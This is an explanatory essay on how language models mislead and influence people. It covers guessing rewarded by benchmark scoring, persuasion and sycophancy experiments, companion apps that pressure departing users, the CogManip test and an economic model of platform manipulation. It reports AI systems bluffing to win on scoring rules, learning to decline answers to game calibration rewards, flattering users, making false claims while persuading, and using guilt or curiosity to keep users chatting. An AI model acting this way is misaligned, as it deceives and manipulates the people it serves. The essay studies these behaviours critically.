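Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests give developers little reason to insist on it. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", and even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains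 invented details.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, concedes that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Instead, tests influence which models developers build and advertise. This argument about incentives is weaker than the mathematical result about the first stage of training.

Unlike flattery, a guess is rewarded only when it is right, so training does not reward the false belief that a wrong guess causes. A wrong guess is therefore a miscommunication rather than a deception, although a user who files her tax return late because of it is harmed either way. The distinction is less clear when the grader makes mistakes. Language models grade some of the ten benchmarks, and they occasionally accept a bluff as correct.

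### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p > k / (1 + k). A tester who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold *t* sets k / (1 + k) equal to *t*, which gives

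k = t / (1 − t).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2 points, and one that is exactly 75 per cent sure breaks even. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of factual questions that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI later published two of its models' results on this test. The last two columns of the table show each model's score on 100 questions under the two scoring rules.

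| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher than the other when errors carry no penalty, but much lower when each error deducts 3 points. With that penalty, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which might have answered fewer questions if their instructions had mentioned a penalty.

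Kalai and colleagues want each question to state how confident a model must be before answering. A user given the wrong opening time wastes a walk, but one given the wrong dose may die, so no single penalty suits both errors. If the question includes the threshold, the same model can answer freely about shops and cautiously about medicines.

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers, and that performance did not suffer severely, particularly in larger models. But a fixed penalty also fixes how confident the model must be before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a developer who wants a different threshold must generally retrain the model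 or choose another one.

Another approach is to make the model state its confidence and reward it when that confidence matches the results. A badly chosen reward formula can backfire. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this with small versions of the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models. Some formulas rewarded a guaranteed failure, declared with almost no confidence, more than an honest attempt at a hard question. The models learned to fail, mostly by declining to answer, which the experiment counted as wrong, and accuracy fell in most of these runs. Formulas without this flaw did not encourage the behaviour, so the approach can work, but it needs as much care as any other training objective.

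### A false belief from true sentences

A penalty for errors assumes that anyone can judge an answer from the question and the answer alone. Kalai and colleagues mention an exception, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes mobile phones. The penalty would not prevent this, because the model could misinterpret the question and still be almost certain of its answer.

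The subscription assistant could make a similar mistake about an insurance policy. In this invented exchange, a customer writes, "My daughter turned 18 last week, and we're flying to Spain on Friday. Does my policy cover hospital treatment there?" The assistant replies, "Your policy covers hospital treatment anywhere in Spain." The customer asks whether she needs to do anything before they leave. The assistant replies, "You do not need to report trips of less than 30 days." Both answers are true, but the policy stops covering children at 18, and the customer boards the plane believing her daughter is insured.

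*Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) applies an account of such failures from the philosophy of language to chatbots. When speakers assert something, they propose adding it to the common ground of the conversation, and later remarks depend on what the others have accepted. Listeners also infer more than the speaker says, because they assume that the speaker is cooperating. If a parent asks whether a child has finished dinner and the child says, "I have eaten my carrots," the parent infers that there is still food on the plate.

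The customer reasons in the same way. She has mentioned the birthday, so she assumes it is common ground. A helpful clerk who knew that the daughter's cover had ended would have said so, so the customer takes the assistant's silence to mean that her daughter is still covered. The assistant answered only the question she typed, but she also wanted to know whether she and her daughter were insured for the trip. Linguists call this broader question the *question under discussion*, and it determines which facts are relevant.

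Sterken and Kirkpatrick turn the theory into eleven criteria, called CONTEXT-ALIGN, for judging developers' design choices. A model should work out what words such as "there" or "tall" mean in the present conversation, maintain the common ground, recognize moves such as promises and requests, and follow the question under discussion. It should also understand and convey implications as people do, and remember relevant facts from earlier conversations as far as privacy allows. It should point out likely misunderstandings, accept corrections without making the user start again, and let users ask what it takes the context to be. It should notice when a conversation mixes audiences or norms that do not belong together. Developers should not apply ethical principles such as honesty in ways that disproportionately impair communication.

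Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that current models fall well short of these criteria, partly because of how they handle memory. A language model processes a conversation as a single string of text with a maximum length, its *context window*. In a very long exchange, the oldest text drops out. If the customer had mentioned the birthday much earlier, the assistant might no longer have had that information when it answered. Developers can enlarge the window, summarise old text or store facts elsewhere, but larger windows cost more and summaries lose detail.

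A developer who makes a chatbot keep more text so that it forgets less can also make *context collapse* more likely. The term originally described how broadcasting and social media merge audiences to whom a speaker would talk differently. A chatbot that retains everything may instead merge topics, for example by answering a question about a bill with advice on a software fault the user reported earlier.

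Prompts are another source of miscommunication. People build up context together as they talk, and adjust it when someone looks puzzled. A chatbot user has to describe much of it in advance, including things a human listener would take for granted. Safety training also gives the system a fixed persona, so it may apply the same rules to a joke among friends as to a formal letter.

These arguments rest on examples rather than measurements, so they do not establish how often such failures happen. Some of the limits are also less firm than Sterken and Kirkpatrick suggest. They write that a user can make a model sarcastic only by "jailbreaking" it (tricking it into ignoring its safety training), but ordinary chatbots will often adopt a sarcastic tone on request. Their point about memory is stronger, because the system still has to pick out which retained facts matter to the question, however large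 its context window.

The remedies they propose are mostly clarifying questions, such as which country a user means or which of two conflicting instructions takes priority. In the insurance example, asking whether the daughter had her own policy would have been enough. But the usual scoring discourages such questions. Kalai and colleagues note that tests with only right and wrong answers give no credit for a request for clarification, and *CharacterFlywheel* found that users often leave such requests unrated. A developer who trains on either signal does little to encourage the assistant to ask them.

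### Accurate enough to trust

Models have become more accurate since Kalai and colleagues wrote. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests them with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and business. Scores range from −100 to 100. Wrong answers are penalised but refusals are not, and a score of 0 means a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the leader scored 13. The best score rose to 33 by April 2026, as Artificial Analysis reported, and to 44 by September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led. The company has since revised the test, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

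The share of wrong answers, which is roughly the percentage correct minus the score, has fallen less. In April, the most accurate model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which got 57 per cent right and scored 20, so it answered about 37 per cent of the questions wrongly. In September, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate, with 67 per cent right and a score of 43, so it answered about 24 per cent wrongly, roughly a third fewer than GPT-5.5.

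When GPT-5.5 did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about 86 per cent of the time (37 out of 43) instead of declining to answer. Fable 5.1 did so about 73 per cent of the time (24 out of 33). Most of Fable 5.1's improvement over GPT-5.5 therefore comes from knowing more, and a smaller part from declining more often. The article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* had already reported that GPT-5.5 knew more than its peers but admitted ignorance less often.

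In Artificial Analysis's September results, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, presumably because it declines to answer nearly every question. A low rate alone therefore doesn't show that an assistant is useful. The questions are also deliberately hard, so people who ask about everyday matters should see fewer errors than these figures suggest.

Users see fluent answers rather than these percentages. Most of the answers are right, and the wrong ones sound just as assured. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that improving a system can make this problem worse, which they call the *accuracy paradox*. As a system improves, people generalise from its overall record to the answer in front of them, so they check less and the remaining errors do more harm.

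Users can end up believing more wrong answers from a more accurate assistant if they check its answers less often. Suppose an assistant gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, and users check 80 per cent of all answers and catch every error in those they check. They end up believing 2 wrong answers in every hundred. A better version gets only 4 per cent wrong, but users check just a quarter of its answers, so they believe 3 in every hundred. If the better version got only 1 per cent wrong, they would believe at most 1, even if they checked nothing. Greater accuracy leads users to believe more wrong answers only when the share of unchecked answers grows by a larger factor than the share of errors shrinks.

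Li and colleagues also describe outputs that are "not inaccurate" but still mislead. An assistant asked what economists think of rent control might correctly summarise the majority view but leave the impression that no one disagrees. It could also mislead through the order of its points, its tone or a simplification, and a sentence-by-sentence fact-check would find no errors.

A confident tone can also hide a model's doubt. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting models to abstain when they are unsure, notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback can amplify overconfident language. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answers matched how often those answers were right, so they were a usable measure of its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning, which was meant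 to improve its answers, made that measure less accurate.

Part of the paradox comes from the definitions. Li and colleagues treat accuracy narrowly, as agreement with reference data, but count flattery, oversimplification and false consensus as hallucinations, so improving accuracy in that sense could hardly eliminate them all. A test of what readers believed after reading an answer would catch many of these faults. Li and colleagues do not advise developers to stop improving accuracy, which they consider necessary but insufficient.

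They also regard hallucination as inherent in systems that predict likely words, but Kalai and colleagues deny that it is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program avoids hallucinating, but it can answer very little. How much an assistant can answer without making things up remains an open question.

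### Mistakes outside a ban on manipulation

Training did not reward the false beliefs about the tax deadline and the daughter's insurance, so evidence about incentives would tend to clear the developer of manipulation. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, which Li and colleagues criticise for focusing on purposeful techniques, fits such cases poorly. The threat of a fine for manipulation would also give a developer no reason to change a scoring rule that rewards guesses.

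Rules on accuracy come closer to addressing miscommunication. Li and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" only from systems it classes as high-risk, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A general assistant that answers health questions will often fall outside that class. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires personal data to be accurate, which is relevant to the Norwegian man about whom ChatGPT invented a story that he had murdered his children, but not to someone who receives the wrong tax deadline. Neither rule deals well with the insurance exchange, in which every statement was accurate.

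Knowing the cause helps a regulator choose a better test. An auditor can detect rewarded guessing by asking a model the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and comparing its error rates, without proving that anyone intended the guessing. The insurance assistant could pass that audit. To find its fault, testers would have to follow whole conversations and then ask customers what they think their policy covers.

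## What experiments show about the effects on people

Researchers study how chatbots affect people by having large numbers of participants talk to one, then measuring what they believe, intend or do. The results bear on three claims that are easily confused: that language models can change people's minds, that they do so by misleading, and that people are harmed in ordinary use. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a model that corrects a smoker's false belief about filters changes his mind and benefits him.

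### Changing political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

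The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points more than the control condition, OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message it had written. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive. Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring arguments to the participant added more than one point, though many people fear this use of AI. Psychological techniques such as reframing an issue in moral terms did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to supply facts and evidence did best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction.

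The small benefit of tailoring does not settle the worry about targeting from the earlier results with simulated users. Fitting an argument about taxes to a voter's age and party is a different task from finding the one user in fifty who gives positive feedback when encouraged to take drugs.

Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised models for persuasion directly. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation therefore does not need a frontier laboratory's budget to build a persuasive chatbot.

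### Against debaters and fundraisers

An effect of ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data. A website matched each participant at random with a human persuader or an AI model, without revealing which. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

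The table shows how far each group of people moved opinions on a scale of 0 to 100, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
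| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

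The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and delivered them in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When held to the debaters' length and pace, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its usual advantage seems to come from the amount of material rather than any special insight into the listener. Disabling copy and paste on the platform may have exaggerated this advantage somewhat, since a real campaigner could keep prepared answers at hand.

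One of the four experiments measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those in the opinion experiments answered, most of them about ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable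 effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but anyone trying to make AI look dangerous would not have selected these results. It is the longest follow-up so far for conversations with AI.

Experiments with very large samples and strong human competitors have therefore established that models can change people's minds in the minutes after a conversation. Whether the change lasts is much less clear. It is also uncertain how often the conditions for persuasion occur outside paid surveys, since few people choose to spend a quarter of an hour reading a stranger's case for a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more to a campaign. However, people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody has tested whether a series of conversations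 would sustain the effect.

All these models were following instructions to persuade, so the experiments measure the influence that a deployer, such as an insurer that wants to sell its savings fund, could exert on purpose. They do not measure the influence of an assistant whose developer wanted only good ratings.

### Whether falsehoods do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check 466,769 factual claims that the models made in the 2025 experiments. On a sample of the claims, its verdicts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The software rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but factors that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The table shows the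 effect of three differences in training.

| Difference in training | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |

Of these results, the middle row comes closest to the problem of unintended deception. The reward model was trained on data about which replies changed real people's minds. Nobody set it up to favour falsehoods, but selecting replies by its scores still produced slightly more of them. The drop in accuracy was small, however. The first row shows a much larger drop, but it is harder to interpret because outsiders do not know how OpenAI's training of the two versions differed.

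When accuracy falls, the false claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims had no additional effect after accounting for the total number of claims. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and a model that tries to make more of them also includes less accurate ones.

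The 2026 experiments gave similar results. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed to a debater's pace. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. This is a correlation between 13 averages, so it cannot prove that the claims themselves changed anyone's mind, but it holds among the human persuaders as well as among the models.

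Listeners were poor at detecting false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up, their answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05, where 1 would be perfect detection). They were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. If neither the audience nor the training objective penalises false claims, training a model to persuade does not discourage it from making them.

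The evidence suggests that pushing AI to be more persuasive exposes people to more falsehoods, but it gives poor support to the stronger claim that AI persuades because it lies. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions that the 2025 study identified, a conversation contained 22 checkable claims, of which about 30 per cent were inaccurate. That makes six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

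True statements can also mislead people, but the experiments offer little evidence about this. Neither study measured what participants would have believed on reflection, which Tarsney's test requires. A participant who heard ten true arguments for a policy and none against it may have ended up further from her considered view or closer to it. It is also unclear whether a large amount of text bypasses judgement. People who receive 294 words at once have less opportunity to think of objections than people who wait for 54, which might suggest that the AI overwhelmed them. But opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect shrank by no larger a proportion than the human persuaders' did.

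### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a chatbot takes a user's side in a conflict. The researchers first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. On 2,000 posts where voters had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. They also endorsed 47 per cent of actions that involved deception, lawbreaking or other harm, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

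Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the percentages may not describe the chatbots people use in late 2026. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers kept only posts that the community had condemned. The study's findings on how flattery affected people are more durable.

Across three preregistered experiments, 2,405 Americans each received advice that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend matters.

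| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to mend matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Endorsement had a much smaller effect on willingness to make amends when people discussed their own lives. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 10 per cent, which is still notable for a single conversation with a machine. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read disapproving advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. Neither a friendly tone nor believing that the advice came from an AI system affected either rating.

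Two features of the design limit the conclusions. It included no neutral adviser, so the differences may arise partly because criticism made people more apologetic, not only because flattery made them less so. Cheng and colleagues say they found neutral replies hard to write because readers often took neutrality for approval. Also, nobody had established who was to blame in the live chats. Some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that told them so would have given good advice. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because outsiders had judged the user to be at fault, but participants in those had no relationship to lose.

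People liked the flattery, which is the most important finding for training. They rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the adviser more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to return to it. Some called the adviser objective or fair when it had merely echoed their own account. The simulated users had rewarded flattery because researchers wrote them that way, but these real people did so of their own accord. The replies they preferred also made them less willing to apologise.

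### When users say goodbye

Another common objective is to increase the time people spend using a system, and the most obvious moment to do so is when someone tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that between 11 and 23 per cent of the chatbot conversations it examined contained a goodbye. The researchers, from Harvard Business School and two companies, then tested how six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, respond to one. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and announced that it was leaving. The researchers then classified the replies.

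Five of the apps used tactics to keep the user from leaving in 37 per cent of cases on average. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish that operates as a public benefit corporation, never did. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted that the user would miss something, implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically stopping the user.

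The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real, not the users. It is also unclear why the apps replied as they did. A company might have written instructions to keep people talking, training that rewarded time spent on the app might have favoured clingy replies, or the model might have imitated romantic fiction. On some of these apps, members of the public also create the characters. De Freitas and colleagues see a link between the replies and business models. The contrast with Flourish fits that, but one app with a different purpose is weak evidence of cause.

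To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion built for the study for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a polite farewell, they stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four messages kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds. The abstract reports increases of up to fourteen times, but the multiple is that large because the baseline was so low, and the strongest tactic added 82 seconds on average.

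Messages that hinted at something unsaid kept people talking out of curiosity, while clinging messages angered them, and they wrote back to complain. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to go. Many were simply being polite. An objective that counts minutes or messages would record all of this as success, even though the users had said they wanted to leave.

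This is fairly strong evidence that a manipulative message can briefly override a stated wish. In a further experiment, people who encountered such tactics reported stronger intentions to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. Companies that use these tactics may therefore eventually lose customers. That risk gives them some reason to avoid the crudest messages, but training a system only on what users do in the ten minutes after a message would not account for it.

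### Scoring models instead of people

Human experiments are slow and expensive, and developers release new models every few months. Automated tests are quicker. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is an automated test built from 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, life plans, purchases, public affairs and rules with unclear limits. In one scenario, a person close to retirement who cannot afford any loss asks whether to keep his pension money in deposits and government bonds or choose products with higher returns.

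GPT-4o plays a person with a given personality and weaknesses, and the model under test plays the assistant for four turns. Each turn, the assistant writes private reasoning and a visible reply. A second copy of GPT-4o reads both and scores 15 tactics, including flattery, false urgency, fabrication, invoking false authority and fostering dependence, from 0 to 10 each, for a total of up to 150. A separate resistance index runs from 0, if the simulated person gives in completely, to 1, if they keep their independent judgement.

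Four of the 13 models averaged more than 30: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four rank high in general ability, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranks just as high and scored lower, so capable models need not score badly. Flattery was among the most frequent tactics, and flat denial of facts never occurred. Fabrication and false authority were rare, but the simulated person's resistance fell most steeply where they appeared.

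Yue and colleagues also changed the assistant's instructions. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer the user, prolong the conversation or increase dependence raised its score for fostering dependence by 0.7 points, while telling it to respect the user's autonomy lowered the score by 1.4. The same changes hardly affected how well the simulated person resisted GPT-5.4. A deployer's hidden instructions can alter the behaviour of a model that its developer has already tested, and the size of the change depends on the model.

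CogManip's total score counts some caution as manipulation. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective, its scores for obfuscation and for holding back its abilities went up, which they attribute to more cautious wording. The simulated person also resisted better in conversations where the model held back more. The strong correlation between high scores and low resistance (−0.89) is weaker evidence than it looks, because versions of one model both played the person and judged the conversation. CogManip can help a developer compare versions of a model and find replies worth reading, but it cannot establish that any of those replies would influence a real person.

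The DeepMind evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues aims to close this gap. Besides counting manipulative cues, it measures changes in people's attitudes and behaviour, in several countries and in areas where mistakes have serious consequences. Both measurements matter because more blatant cues don't always have larger effects. In the companion experiment, a mild remark about one more thing kept people engaged more than twice as long as the more blatant "I exist solely for you".

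### Harm in ordinary use

The claim that people come to harm in everyday use has the weakest experimental support. There is decent evidence of exposure, since commercial models endorsed bad behaviour and commercial apps pressed departing users to stay. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which almost a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it. But the outcomes that researchers measured were opinions, stated intentions, about a minute of extra chat and what happened to a £1 bonus. None of the studies followed users for months to see whether they lost friends, money or health, or compared them with similar people who used a less flattering system.

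Average effects would also miss manipulation that worked on only a few people. If 2 per cent of the 800 participants in the live-chat experiment were especially vulnerable, each group had about eight of them. Flattery could have severely affected the eight who received it without visibly changing the average. Cheng and colleagues found that personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely altered their results, so susceptibility to mild flattery seems widespread. That finding does not extend to people in a mental health crisis, and no ethics committee would allow an experiment that encouraged them to stop taking medication. Evidence about the most serious cases has to come from other sources, including the lawsuits that allege them, where it is harder to separate the chatbot's influence from other causes.

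Developers can study ordinary users more easily because they have comparisons that outside researchers lack, such as OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI could also have asked users of both versions a month later whether they had followed the model's advice and whether they regretted it.

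## Why governments might intervene, and the case that they need not

The case for government intervention against manipulative AI is that markets largely fail to correct it. Markets correct many other bad products because customers notice what is wrong with them. A restaurant that serves cold soup, for example, loses customers to the one next door.

The argument for regulation rests on four claims. Users usually cannot tell that an assistant has manipulated them, so they neither complain nor leave. The developer or deployer gains from the manipulation through ratings, renewals or sales. Some of the harm falls on people who never used the product, such as the wife of a man whose chatbot assured him he had nothing to apologise for. A company that stops manipulating users loses customers to rivals that continue. If all this is true, the market will supply more manipulation than people would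 accept if they understood it, even if every company would prefer to be honest. Economists call this a *market failure*, a standard reason for regulation. Opponents of regulation dispute several of these claims.

### A model of behavioural manipulation

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out when a seller's superior knowledge hurts its customers. In the model, an online platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and at first neither side knows which. A bad product eventually gives the user an experience that reveals it is bad, called "bad news", while a good product never does.

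Some bad products are also *glossy*, meaning that something makes them seem better than they are for a time, and they produce no bad news during that time. Acemoglu and colleagues mention mobile games that let new players win early, and an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), adds credit cards and subscriptions with delayed costs. The subscription assistant would be recommending a glossy product if it suggested a savings fund with a first-year bonus and high fees from the third year.

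The user knows that glossy products exist but not which ones they are. As time passes without bad news, she becomes more confident in the product she has. Suppose she starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely to be good, and a fifth of bad products are glossy. If gloss never wears off, her confidence rises towards

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

The platform always charges what she expects the product to be worth, so the price rises from 0.50 towards 0.83. As long as the platform knows no more than she does, she breaks even on average, because she overpays for some products and underpays for others. The platform offers the product she thinks most likely to be good, and moves to the next one if there is bad news about it.

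Then the platform collects data on what similar people bought, viewed and reviewed, and learns which products are glossy for her. The data do not directly show quality, but only bad products are glossy in the model, so the platform knows that every glossy product is bad. It also knows that a non-glossy product is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56, slightly more than the user thinks. Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* quotes Makhdoumi on impulse buying, whose mechanisms platforms can predict and exploit.

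How the platform uses this knowledge depends on how long gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, a glossy product will soon disappoint her, and the platform will have to start again with another product at a lower price. It does better by offering her a product without gloss. She pays 0.50 at first for something worth 0.56 on average, so she and the platform both gain. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the *helpfulness effect*.

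If gloss lasts for years, the *manipulation effect* is stronger. A product without gloss has a 44 per cent chance of being bad, and bad news would end the rise in its price. A glossy product carries no such risk for a long time. The platform therefore offers the glossy product, and the user pays between 0.50 and 0.83 for something worth nothing. More data raises the platform's profit in both cases, but benefits the user only when gloss fades quickly.

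A bigger catalogue can make this worse. With the same figures, one product in ten is glossy, so the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product is 41 per cent with five products, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. If gloss lasts and the user considers all the products about equally promising, the platform will offer a glossy one whenever it has one. With these figures, the theorem implies that every product added after the third makes her worse off. A bigger catalogue gives the platform more opportunities to find something that will mislead this particular person, although wider choice is normally good for customers. A language model composes its answers instead of picking them from a stock, so if each possible answer counts as a product, its catalogue is practically unlimited.

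### What the model assumes

The results are theorems, and Acemoglu and colleagues did not test them on any real platform. They assume that the platform identifies glossy products perfectly and that only bad products are glossy, although they say the main results still hold when they relax these assumptions. The model also has only one platform, so a disappointed user cannot switch to a competitor.

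The most important assumption is that the user makes only one mistake. She does not realise how much the platform knows, so she draws no conclusions from what it offers her. If she did realise, she could treat any offer other than the product she rates highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer use its data against her. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people will learn to do this as they get used to such platforms.

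The model's most useful result for policy is that the harm depends on how long a user takes to discover the manipulation. Manipulation is therefore more profitable in pension advice than in instructions for cancelling a standing order, which the user can soon check. The model does not require bad intentions, since a program trained to maximise revenue could learn to make the same offers.

### Why laboratories underinvest in safety

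The model has no competing developers and no third parties, but both are central to *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024). AI companies gain a great deal from being first. When GPT-3 and then ChatGPT put OpenAI ahead, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind and Meta hurried to catch up. In such a race, money spent on safety is not available for more profitable work, and a company may be reluctant to use a safeguard that makes its product less impressive. Cautious companies can fall behind until those most willing to take risks dominate the field.

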